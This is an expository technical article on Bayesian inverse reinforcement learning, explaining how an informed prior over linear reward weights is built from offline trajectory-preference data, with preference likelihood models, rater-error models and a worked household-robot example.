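# Building a prior over reward parameters from offline preference data in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

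## What is inferred, and what makes a prior informed

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour with numbers, from evidence about the agent or person whose reward it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that scores well. Designers often get the function wrong. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a simulated car that was rewarded for speed on a highway and learned to spin in circles.

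Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to every candidate reward and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. The evidence may be a record of someone doing the task well, or a stored set of comparisons in which a person marked the better of two pieces of behaviour. Developers of generative models already hold a great deal of comparison data, and new human judgements are expensive, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from the stored data. An *informed prior* is a belief about the reward that a learner extracts from stored data and uses as the starting point for further learning.

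### Trajectories, policies and a linear reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent takes an action, and the environment moves it to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, H, and the sequence of states and actions in an episode is a trajectory, τ. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The same policy can produce different trajectories because both the policy and the environment may involve chance.

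A reward that could be any function of any trajectory would be far too large a thing to learn from a modest file of comparisons. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, make the standard simplification. (Their algorithm, PSPL, short for Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, is the main recent treatment of the subject.) Each state and action has a short list of numerical features, and the features of a trajectory are the sums over its steps:

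φ(τ) = φ(s₁, a₁) + … + φ(s_H, a_H)

The reward of the trajectory is then a weighted sum of its features:

r_θ(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θ_dφ_d(τ)

The learner knows the features φ and must infer their weights. The vector of weights, θ, is the reward parameter. Abbeel and Ng made the same assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), where they described an expert as trying to maximise a linear combination of known features. If a person cares about something that no feature records, θ cannot represent it, however many comparisons the learner sees.

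PSPL also treats the environment's transition probabilities as unknown and keeps a separate distribution over them. The stored trajectories inform this distribution too, because they record which state followed each action. The discussion below concerns θ.

### Why the answer is a distribution

Evidence about behaviour is almost always consistent with more than one reward function. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts from this fact and characterises the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes useless members, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour (Arora and Doshi, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

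In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir describe an example with four states. The expert's policy keeps returning to state 1, where the expert's action leads at random to state 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. State 1 may be valuable in itself, or it may be the way to reach a valuable state 2 or state 3. The observed actions fit all three explanations, so an algorithm that returned a single reward would have to choose one for reasons outside the data. Ramachandran and Amir concluded that the answer should be a probability distribution over rewards.

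Bayes' rule supplies it. Write D for the data. Then

Pr(θ | D) = Pr(D | θ) · Pr(θ) / Pr(D)

Pr(θ) is the prior, the belief about θ before seeing the data. Pr(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if θ were the true reward parameter. The left-hand side is the posterior, the belief about θ after seeing the data. The denominator is the same for every θ and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so people usually drop it and write ∝ ("is proportional to") instead of an equals sign.

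In Ramachandran and Amir's version, the data were demonstrations, a list of states and the actions an expert took in them. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that stays the same over time, and they modelled an action as more probable the better it is in the long run under θ. Unlike earlier methods, theirs did not need the expert's complete policy or require the expert to be infallible, and it could combine evidence from several experts.

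Comparisons entered this framework gradually. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) recast the Bayesian problem as preference elicitation, but they inferred the observed agent's preferences from its behaviour. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had the learner show an expert two short trajectories from the same starting state and ask which was closer to the desired behaviour. They rightly argued that someone who cannot ride a simulated bicycle well may still recognise good riding. However, their posterior was over the parameters of a policy and did not include a reward.

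Palan and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons to infer a distribution over reward weights. They began with a uniform prior over all weight vectors of length at most one, updated it on a person's demonstrations, and used the result as the prior for a second stage in which the person answered comparison questions. They chose this order because a demonstration provides a lot of rough information, while a comparison provides less information but is more accurate. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), describes the belief after the first stage as an "informative but imprecise prior". Researchers were therefore using one stage's posterior as the next stage's prior some years before the practice had a name.

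### The informed prior

Let D₀ be an offline preference dataset: a fixed, previously collected set of trajectory pairs, each with a label saying which trajectory was preferred. Let ν₀ be the starting prior, the belief about θ before any of these data. The informed prior ν₁ is

ν₁(θ) ∝ Pr(D₀ | θ) · ν₀(θ)

Mathematically this is an ordinary posterior, and only its use makes it a prior. When new data H arrive, the learner computes

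Pr(θ | D₀, H) ∝ Pr(H | θ) · ν₁(θ)

and never has to open the old file again. The shortcut is exact provided that, once θ is fixed, the old data are of no further help in predicting the new. That condition can fail. A person with a mistaken idea of the reward will probably carry the same mistake into the next batch of answers, and the learner then needs a belief about the mistake as well as one about θ.

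The name came from work on demonstrations. In *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023) studied bandits, which are single-step decision problems where the learner repeatedly picks one option from a fixed set and receives a noisy reward. Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits, draws one θ at random from the current belief, takes the option that would be best if that θ were correct, and updates the belief using the reward. If it starts from a vague belief, it picks poor options in many rounds. To reduce these poor early choices, Hao and colleagues first applied Bayes' rule to an expert's recorded choices, then started Thompson sampling from the result, which they called an "informative prior".

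Hao and colleagues measured that cost as regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best option. In their simulations, the learner received ten demonstrations and then played 1,000 rounds of its own, with results averaged over 100 runs. A learner that used only the rewards recorded in the demonstrations did slightly better than one that ignored the demonstrations. A learner that also treated the expert's choices as evidence did much better, and its advantage grew with the expert's skill. In the main runs, the simulated expert chose exactly as the algorithm assumed, which favors the method. They also tried an expert who followed a different rule, and the learner that used both rewards and choices still did much better than the others.

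The phrase "informed prior distribution" appears in a companion paper, *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Hao, Jain, Tang and Wen, which moved from bandits to multi-step problems. In the version they analysed, the learner knew the reward but not the environment's transition probabilities, and the expert's choices were evidence about those probabilities. *Informed Posterior Sampling* (2023) extends the approach to tasks in which the objective is long-run average reward and the learner has few demonstrations.

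*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) returns to the bandit setting and builds ν₁ from stored preference comparisons instead of demonstrations. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the family of methods that tunes generative models on human judgements.) The learner then receives numerical scores in the online phase. The method is intended for two uses. In the first, an automatic rating model supplies the scores, because questioning people one at a time during training costs too much. In the second, a system that has learned the tastes of a general population has to adapt quickly to a single user.

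PSPL kept the formula, replaced the bandit's single options with trajectories, and used comparisons for the online feedback too. It also changed the goal to minimizing simple regret, which is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the one finally chosen. The learner can therefore try bad policies along the way without penalty. Agnihotri's doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), presents the bandit and trajectory versions in consecutive chapters.

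An informed prior, in the later sense, gets its added information from data. Ramachandran and Amir earlier used "informative prior" for one that includes knowledge of the subject built in by hand. In their adventure-game experiment, they assumed that similar situations carry related rewards, and priors with this assumption performed better than priors without it. Agnihotri and colleagues call ν₀ the "uninformed prior" in both papers. That name is a little misleading, and "starting prior" is safer, because ν₀ is a normal distribution whose mean and spread someone has to choose, and it may already contain a good deal of information.

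### Raters and experts

A person can have two roles, rater and expert. A rater compares and labels pairs of trajectories. An expert acts, and the learner assumes that the expert is pursuing the reward that the learner is trying to infer. One person may fill both roles, but need not. When annotators compare two answers from a language model, for example, they are the raters, but the model produced the answers. A dataset's behaviour policy is the policy that produced its trajectories, and it may belong to an expert, a half-trained program or a random number generator.

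Even when the rater and the expert are the same person, labels and actions can imply different rewards. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they themselves drove.

The literature uses words such as "expert" and "rater" loosely. Wilson and colleagues call the person who answers comparison questions an expert. In the 2024 bandit paper, Agnihotri and colleagues use both "rater" and "expert" for whoever supplied the preferences, and the introduction to the PSPL paper treats the rater's competence as equivalent to the behaviour policy behind the dataset. The distinction between the rater and whoever produced the trajectories matters because Pr(D₀ | θ) has two parts. The preference likelihood, which is the probability of each label given the two trajectories and θ, depends on the rater. The trajectory likelihood, which is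 the probability that those trajectories would be in the dataset given θ, carries information about θ only if the reward in some way guided whoever produced them. If a learner mistakes randomly generated trajectories for an expert's work, its estimate will shift towards whatever reward happens to favour them, and the labels will have to offset that shift.

### A running example

For example, a household robot's trajectories might have two features, the number of rooms it cleans and the number of plants it waters. The learner considers three candidates for θ, the parameters of the owner's reward. Under A = (1, 0), only cleaned rooms count; under B = (0, 1), only watered plants count; and under C = (1, 1), both count equally. The starting prior gives each candidate a probability of one third.

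The stored data contain four trajectories in two pairs. In pair 1 the rater preferred the first trajectory to the second, and in pair 2 the third to the fourth. Multiplying features by weights gives the reward of each trajectory under each candidate:

| Trajectory | Features | Reward under A | Reward under B | Reward under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (preferred in pair 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
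| Second | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third (preferred in pair 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the reward gap between the two trajectories in a pair will matter later, and we can compute it from the difference in their features. For pair 1, the first trajectory's features minus the second's are (2, −1), so the first leads by 2 under A and by 1 under C, and trails by 1 under B. For pair 2, the third's minus the fourth's are (−1, 2), so the third trails by 1 under A, and leads by 2 under B and by 1 under C.

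Suppose that the rater never errs and that the trajectories carry no information about θ. Then a label has probability one under every candidate that agrees with it and zero under the others. Pair 1 rules out B and leaves A and C at one half each. This belief is already a small informed prior, and the learner can update it on pair 2 without revisiting pair 1. Pair 2 rules out A, which leaves C with probability one.

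Certainty after two answers should arouse suspicion. If the owner really cared only about clean rooms and ticked the wrong box in pair 2, the true θ now has probability zero, and no later evidence can bring it back. A usable method needs a likelihood that makes disagreement improbable without making it impossible. The whole task then runs as follows:

1. State how probable each preference label is for a given θ.
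2. Allow for a rater who is careless or has the wrong idea of the reward.
3. Decide whether the trajectories are themselves evidence about θ, given who or what produced them.
4. Choose the starting prior ν₀.
5. Compute the informed prior ν₁, usually by approximation, and check it.
6. Use ν₁ to collect new preferences or to choose a policy.

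## Turning a preference between two trajectories into a likelihood

A preference likelihood gives the probability, for any candidate θ, that the rater prefers the first trajectory in a pair. This probability should be close to one when the first trajectory scores far higher under θ, close to zero when it scores far lower, and one half when the two score the same. Most work uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

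### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose that the rater picks each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. Then

Pr(τ₀ preferred) = exp(β r_θ(τ₀)) / [exp(β r_θ(τ₀)) + exp(β r_θ(τ₁))]

The constant β is the rater's deliberateness. At β = 0 both trajectories get probability one half, and as β grows the rater picks the higher-scoring one more and more reliably. Dividing the top and bottom by the top leaves only the gap between the two rewards:

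Pr(τ₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r_θ(τ₀) − r_θ(τ₁)]))

The reward is a weighted sum of features, so this gap is the inner product θ·x, where x = φ(τ₀) − φ(τ₁) is the feature difference. (To compute an inner product, multiply each weight by the matching entry of x and add up the results.) With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function, the model becomes

Pr(τ₀ preferred | τ₀, τ₁, θ) = σ(β θ·x)

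Agnihotri and colleagues use this formula in PSPL, except that they replace θ with the rater's estimate, which may be mistaken. For now, we assume that the rater knows θ exactly and errs only at random.

The same formula also follows from assuming that the rater sees each trajectory's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the probability of picking the first trajectory is exactly σ(β θ·x). Other error distributions give other models.

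For a whole dataset, let xₙ be the features of the preferred trajectory in pair n minus those of the rejected one. The likelihood of all N labels is the product

σ(β θ·x₁) · σ(β θ·x₂) · … · σ(β θ·x_N)

Many methods minimise the negative logarithm of this product, called the cross-entropy loss, and keep only the θ that minimises it. A Bayesian learner multiplies the product by the starting prior and keeps the whole distribution. The logarithm of each factor is a concave function of θ, so with a normal starting prior this distribution has a single peak.

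### Updating the robot's beliefs

In the running example, the reward gaps under A, B and C are 2, −1 and 1 for pair 1, and −1, 2 and 1 for pair 2. With β = 1, the logistic function turns these gaps into likelihoods, and Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

| Candidate | Starting prior | Likelihood of label 1 | Belief after pair 1 | Likelihood of label 2 | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
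| A (rooms only) | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.468 | 0.269 | 0.235 |
| B (plants only) | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.143 | 0.881 | 0.235 |
| C (both equally) | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.389 | 0.731 | 0.530 |

C is the most probable candidate because it makes both labels fairly likely. A fits label 1 best and B fits label 2 best, but each makes the other label unlikely. The same answers from a rater who never made mistakes would have made C certain. Here C's probability is only slightly above one half, and if the owner ticked the wrong box in pair 2, later answers can still shift probability back to A.

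### What the formula assumes

Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that a rater prefers one trajectory to another depends only on the difference in their total rewards. A robot that waters the plants first and one that waters them last have the same features, so under the model the rater is indifferent between them. Two nearly identical trajectories are probably easier to compare than two very different ones with the same reward difference, but the formula gives both comparisons the same error rate.

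The product over labels assumes that the answers are independent given θ. Suppose the owner answers each of the two pairs five times and always gives the same answer. The formula raises the probability of C from 0.530 to 0.967. If the owner just remembered the first answers and repeated them, the extra eight labels add no information, and the probability should still be 0.530. Stored datasets often contain many labels from each rater, so this overconfidence is a real risk.

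Because reward gaps add, the preference probabilities for two pairs can determine the probability for a third. If the rater prefers a to b and b to c, each with probability 0.731, then each reward gap is 1 when β = 1. The gap between a and c is therefore 2, so the rater must prefer a to c with probability 0.881. Statisticians call this additive property linear stochastic transitivity. A weaker version requires only that a rater who usually prefers a to b, and b to c, also usually prefers a to c.

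Raters who seem sensible can violate even the weak version. For example, an owner might compare the number of clean rooms, but compare the plants instead when the two numbers differ by at most one. Given three trajectories with features (3, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2), this owner prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but also the first to the third. No θ can reproduce that cycle. A learner that fits Bradley-Terry to these preferences will still obtain a posterior, and nothing in the posterior itself will show that something is wrong.

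Recent statistical work suggests that such failures are common. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) argues that transitivity may be unrealistic when several skills or strategies are involved. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) developed tests for cycles in comparisons that record how much better one item is than another, and found substantial, previously unnoticed intransitivity in real data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) addresses the weaker condition. Cycle tests need items that appear in several comparisons. In an offline preference dataset, a trajectory may appear in only one pair, so testing for cycles may require having raters compare some trajectories with several others.

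Despite these doubts, Bradley-Terry remains the usual model in offline preference-based learning, according to Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They found that rewards fitted with it on two simulated walking tasks bunched towards the middle of the range and matched the true rewards poorly. They attribute the mismatch to over-optimisation of a learned reward, which they expect to be worst when labels are scarce, so the result is weak evidence about whether people choose as Bradley and Terry assumed.

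### Other error curves, rankings and ties

The logistic curve is one choice among many. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, write the general form as F(gap), where F never decreases and F(z) + F(−z) = 1. The main alternative is the probit model, which goes back to Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. It assumes normally distributed errors of perception, and gives

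Pr(τ₀ preferred) = Φ(θ·x / s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the error in the perceived gap. With s = 1.7, the curve nearly coincides with the logistic curve at β = 1. The running example then ends at 0.242, 0.242 and 0.515, almost the same as before.

The two models differ mainly in the probability they assign to choosing a much worse trajectory. When the true gap is 6, the rater chooses the worse trajectory about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 4,800 under this probit model. A single misclick can therefore shift a probit posterior much further. Probit is useful when the errors are the sum of many small influences, or when the learner must also average over normally distributed uncertainty about the rater. That average has a simple formula because the sum of independent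 normal variables is also normal.

Sometimes the rater ranks several trajectories at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of all K trajectories, then the best of those left, and so on:

Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ ≻ … ≻ τ_K) = ∏ₖ exp(β r_θ(τₖ)) / [exp(β r_θ(τₖ)) + … + exp(β r_θ(τ_K))]

With two trajectories, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry. Splitting a longer ranking into pairs and applying Bradley-Terry to each exaggerates the evidence, because the pairs are not independent. Suppose the owner ranks the first trajectory of the running example above the third, and the third above the second. Under Plackett-Luce with β = 1, this ranking is about 6 times as probable under A as under B. Treating the ranking as three independent pairs would make the ratio about 17.

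Ties need a third outcome. Writing z for β θ·x, the Davidson model has

Pr(τ₀ preferred) = e^(z/2) / (e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2) + κ)

Pr(tie) = κ / (e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2) + κ)

where κ controls how often the rater declares a tie, and κ = 0 brings back Bradley-Terry. The Rao-Kupper model instead supposes that the rater overlooks gaps below a threshold t, so that the probability of preferring the first is σ(z − t), that of preferring the second is σ(−z − t), and the remainder goes to a tie. It is the natural choice if "same" means "I can't see a difference".

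A tie is evidence that the two rewards are close. If the owner had called pair 1 a tie, the Davidson model with κ = 1 would lower the probability of A from 0.333 to 0.285 and raise B and C to 0.358 each, because the gap is widest under A. Yang and colleagues allow an "equal" label, but their loss function gives it no weight. A common compromise is to count a tie as half a vote for each trajectory. The resulting factor, 1 / (e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)), has the same shape as the Davidson tie probability when κ is very small, so it is a reasonable approximation if ties are rare.

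### Judging decisions instead of rewards

All of these models assume that people compare the rewards collected along each trajectory. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes that people judge how good the agent's decisions were. Its model applies to segments, which are pieces of a trajectory, and the difference between the two assumptions matters most when a segment ends before the task is finished.

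Let V(s) be the best total reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the best it can expect if it first takes action a. The regret of a segment is the sum, over its steps, of V(s) − Q(s, a), or how much each action cost compared with the best one available. (Simple regret, by contrast, measures the finally chosen policy.) An optimal segment has zero regret. The probability of preferring the first segment is then

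Pr(σ₀ preferred) = σ(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₀))

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the two segments and the σ in front of the bracket is still the logistic function. If actions have predictable effects, regret simplifies to V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)], so a segment gets credit for leaving the agent in a good position.

For example, suppose the household robot is three moves from its charger. Each move costs 1, reaching the charger earns 10 and ends the episode, and a pile of crumbs worth 1 lies two moves in the opposite direction. The best plan is to go straight to the charger, for a total of 7. Compare two segments of two moves each:

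| Segment | Summed reward | Best total from the end state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the charger | −2 | 9 | 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0 |
| Two moves away, collecting the crumbs | −1 | 5 | 7 − (−1 + 5) = 3 |

If raters judge by summed reward, they will choose the crumbs with probability 0.73, but if they judge by regret, they will choose the charger with probability 0.95. Most people would probably choose the charger, since the robot with the crumbs is now five moves from where it should be.

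The summed-reward and regret models can also disagree when outcomes depend on luck. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. If the prize is 9, the gamble's expected reward is −0.5, so the safe action is better. A rater who goes by summed reward will still prefer a gamble that won to the safe action, while a rater who goes by regret will tend to prefer the safe action whatever the outcome.

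To find out which model better describes human preferences, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Coins, roadblocks and road surfaces carried smaller rewards or penalties. The subjects learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed subjects who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

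Because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate both summed reward and regret for every segment and see which predicted the answers better. They fitted one scaling factor for each model and measured cross-entropy loss on held-out answers, where lower is better. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. The geometric mean probability assigned to the actual answers was therefore 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. Neither summed reward nor regret predicts individual answers well, although no model could have reached zero loss because "same" answers counted as half a vote each way. Among pairs with the same gap in summed reward, subjects also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which is consistent with regret's advantage.

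The regret model also worked better when the learner did not know the rewards. With roughly 20 to 90 human preferences, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which performed worse than driving at random without it, so the comparison was not biased against that model. However, they tested only one game, which had no randomness, and they had told the subjects exactly how much everything in it was worth.

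How people answer also depends on how they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer subjects towards a preference model based on either summed reward or regret, without changing the rewards. Showing subjects each segment's summed reward or regret worked, as did training them to use one of the two. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up, subjects trained on one game and tested on another did not conform to one of the models, possibly because of fatigue. Offline preference datasets should therefore include the instructions and the exact question alongside the labels, because later users will need them to choose a likelihood.

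The two models give identical probabilities when both segments start in the same state and finish the task, and chance plays no part. PSPL compares whole episodes of a fixed length, so no reward remains to be earned after the last step, but the models can still disagree when the starting states differ or chance affects the outcome. Most language model training treats the whole answer as a single decision, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the models then effectively disappear.

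Regret is the negative sum of the optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), so the regret formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry with the advantage in place of the reward. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, it will therefore tend to learn the advantage and treat it as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this error.

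However, the regret model requires a lot of computation for a Bayesian learner. V and Q depend on θ, so the learner must solve the whole decision problem for each candidate θ before it can evaluate a single label. Knox and colleagues used an approximation to avoid this. The gap in regret is also generally not linear in θ, so a single peak is no longer guaranteed. When the environment's transition probabilities are unknown, as in PSPL, they also affect V and Q, so the learner can no longer update its beliefs about θ and the environment separately. Bradley-Terry seems the sensible default for whole episodes from a common starting state with little randomness, but the human evidence favours regret for short clips cut from the middle of a task.

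### A set of rewards instead of a likelihood

It is also possible to avoid modelling the rater's errors altogether. Kim and colleagues keep every reward function that agrees with the labels to within a tolerance ε. In the linear setting, with xₙ again the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the rejected one, their set contains every θ that satisfies

θ·xₙ ≥ −ε for every pair n

with bounds on the size of the rewards. Each label is a linear constraint, so the set has flat sides and a computer can search it efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

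For the robot, the constraints are 2θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ −ε and 2θ₂ − θ₁ ≥ −ε, with both weights between −1 and 1. With ε = 1, the set includes A, B and C. With ε = 0, it excludes A and B and becomes a wedge around C in which neither weight is more than twice the other. The wedge includes θ = (0, 0), which is consistent with every label because it makes all trajectories equally good. A negative tolerance excludes this useless solution by requiring the preferred trajectory to be better by a margin. At ε = −1 the set contains only C, and below that it is empty.

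The linear program has the advantage of not depending on the shape of the error curve. Kim and colleagues give an example with three options and a rater who always prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. If the data contain more than about 40 times as many comparisons of the first two options as of the last two, and none between the first and third, then fitting Bradley-Terry ranks the second option highest. The linear program ranks all three correctly. But the example is better evidence against a badly chosen β than against Bradley-Terry itself, because the fit fixes β at 1 and limits the length of θ even though the rater never errs. Without that limit, the fit would widen both gaps and recover the correct order.

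Their simulation has a similar weakness, because the simulated rater also made no mistakes, which is the easiest case for a method that treats each label as a constraint. In a random environment with ten states and two actions, the linear program's error fell quickly as the number of comparisons grew, while a Bradley-Terry method's error fell more slowly.

The set-based approach loses a lot of information when the rater makes mistakes. If 99 answers to a question go one way and one goes the other, the constraints are the same as if the answers had split evenly, because repeating a constraint adds nothing. The user has to raise ε until the set can accommodate the worst label, and Kim and colleagues suggest finding a workable value by starting high and lowering it until the set becomes trivial or empty. They prove that a reward in the set will usually agree, to within ε, with new labels on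 pairs drawn in the same way. With 1,000 comparisons, the bound on the chance of disagreement is about 4% at 95% confidence. They do not guarantee that the reward is close to the true one, whereas methods that assume a preference model can do so when their assumptions hold.

The set's main drawback for building an informed prior is that it contains no probabilities. Restricting the starting prior to the set and rescaling it would permanently give every θ outside the set probability zero, and the labels would not distinguish between those inside. The set is more useful as a check on a fitted likelihood. If it is empty for every negative ε, however close to zero, then no θ ranks every preferred trajectory strictly above its rejected counterpart. Some labels then conflict with each other or with the chosen features, and it is worth finding out which ones before trusting the posterior.

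## Allowing for a rater who is noisy or mistaken

The Bradley-Terry likelihood allows for occasional slips, but it assumes that the rater knows θ. A rater may instead be mistaken about the reward. For example, the robot's owner might ask a housemate to compare trajectories on the owner's behalf. If the housemate overestimates how much the owner cares about plants, that mistake will affect every answer, however careful the housemate is.

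### Carelessness and misconception

Hao and colleagues modelled the two errors separately for experts who choose among bandit options, and Agnihotri and colleagues applied the same model to raters in PSPL. The rater has a personal estimate of the reward parameter, ϑ, drawn once from a normal distribution around the truth:

ϑ ~ N(θ, I/λ²)

Each entry of ϑ is the matching entry of θ plus an independent error with variance 1/λ². The constant λ is the rater's knowledgeability. The rater then compares every pair using ϑ:

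Pr(τ₀ preferred | τ₀, τ₁, ϑ) = σ(β ϑ·x)

Agnihotri and colleagues use "competence" to mean a rater's β and λ together. A tired specialist has a high λ and a low β, while a confident newcomer has the reverse and gives consistent answers that may be wrong. As λ grows, ϑ approaches θ and the model becomes ordinary Bradley-Terry.

The model also fits cases in which nobody is mistaken. If a system trained on pooled labels has to adapt to one user, ϑ can stand for the general taste and θ for the user's. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest reading λ here as how closely the two align.

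The normal distribution is convenient, but it assumes the rater is equally likely to err in any direction. Many real misconceptions go in one direction, such as the belief that longer answers are better. The single λ also depends on the units of the features, because an error of 0.5 in a weight matters more for a feature that goes up to 100 than for one that goes up to 2.

### What more labels can fix

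The rater's random errors are independent across comparisons, so they average out over many labels. The error in ϑ is the same in every comparison, so collecting more labels does not remove it.

To see the limit, consider one direction in feature space and a standard normal starting prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited labels on suitable pairs and a known, finite β, the learner can work out ϑ exactly. But ϑ is only one measurement of θ, with error variance 1/λ². Bayes' rule for normal distributions adds the precisions (the reciprocals of the variances), 1 for the prior and λ² for the measurement, so

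Var(θ | ϑ) = 1 / (1 + λ²)

The posterior variance is 0.2 at λ = 2 and 0.0004 at λ = 50. The posterior mean is λ²ϑ / (1 + λ²), so at λ = 2 the learner's estimate should be 80% of the rater's estimate, ϑ.

A rough calculation shows how soon the limit matters. If β = 1, the feature difference is 1 and the rater finds the two trajectories nearly equal, N labels measure ϑ with a variance of about 4/N. The total measurement variance is then 1/λ² + 4/N, which gives these posterior variances for θ:

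| Labels | λ = 2 | λ = 50 | Rater knows θ exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.0044 | 0.0040 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0 |

At λ = 2, noise and misconception contribute equally to the error after 16 labels, and labels beyond the first hundred add almost nothing. At λ = 50, they contribute equally only after 10,000 labels. Agnihotri and colleagues used λ = 50 and 1,000 stored pairs in their main comparison with other algorithms, so the rater's misconception probably had little effect there.

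The limit also applies to new labels if the same person provides them. If the learner only has to decide whether one weight is positive or negative, it will still get the sign wrong with probability arctan(1/λ)/π after unlimited questions, which is about 15% at λ = 2 and 0.6% at λ = 50. This is hard to reconcile with PSPL's main theorem, whose bound on simple regret shrinks to zero as online episodes accumulate, even for a fixed λ. The algorithm uses one ϑ for both stored and new labels, and the learner cannot work out how far ϑ is from θ from any number of answers based on ϑ.

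### Labels that share a mistake

Agnihotri and colleagues write the probability of the offline dataset as a product with one factor per pair, each conditional on θ. That product is exact if the factors are conditional on ϑ. Given θ alone, the labels are dependent, because an answer that reveals the rater's misconception also helps to predict the next answer. The correct likelihood multiplies first and then averages over what the rater might believe:

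Pr(labels | θ) = ∫ σ(β ϑ·x₁) · … · σ(β ϑ·x_N) p(ϑ | θ) dϑ

In the running example, suppose the housemate is right about the owner's reward with probability 0.8 and mistakes it for each of the other two candidates with probability 0.1. With β = 1, the original two labels raise the probability of C to 0.47, compared with 0.53 for a rater who knows θ.

Now suppose the housemate answers each pair 100 times, with fresh attention each time, and 73 of the 100 answers for each pair match the original label. The model predicts almost exactly these frequencies for someone who believes in C. The learner can be practically certain that the housemate believes in C, but the probability that C is the owner's reward is still only 0.8. If the learner instead averages over the housemate's possible beliefs separately for each label and then multiplies the results, it gets a probability above 0.999999, because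 it treats the housemate as forming a new opinion before every answer.

PSPL's practical version avoids the error by estimating θ and ϑ together. For the stored labels, it minimises

−[ln σ(β ϑ·x₁) + … + ln σ(β ϑ·x_N)] + (λ²/2) ‖θ − ϑ‖² + (starting prior's penalty on θ)

The labels affect ϑ directly but affect θ only through the squared distance between θ and ϑ. If λ is small, that link is weak and θ stays near the starting prior. Hao and colleagues point out that a learner therefore automatically discounts an ignorant expert. If the same rater will answer later questions, the learner should keep the joint distribution of θ and ϑ as its informed prior. For an unrelated rater, it can average over the old ϑ and keep only the distribution of θ.

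### The cost of a wrong β

All of this requires values for β and λ. If we return to an owner who knows θ, the two labels in the running example lead to very different beliefs depending on β:

| Assumed β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.987 |

If the true β is 1 but the learner assumes 5, the learner becomes almost certain of C on evidence that barely favours it. The learner can't detect this error from the two labels, because their probability, averaged over the three candidates, is nearly the same for both values (0.336 when β = 1 and 0.333 when β = 5).

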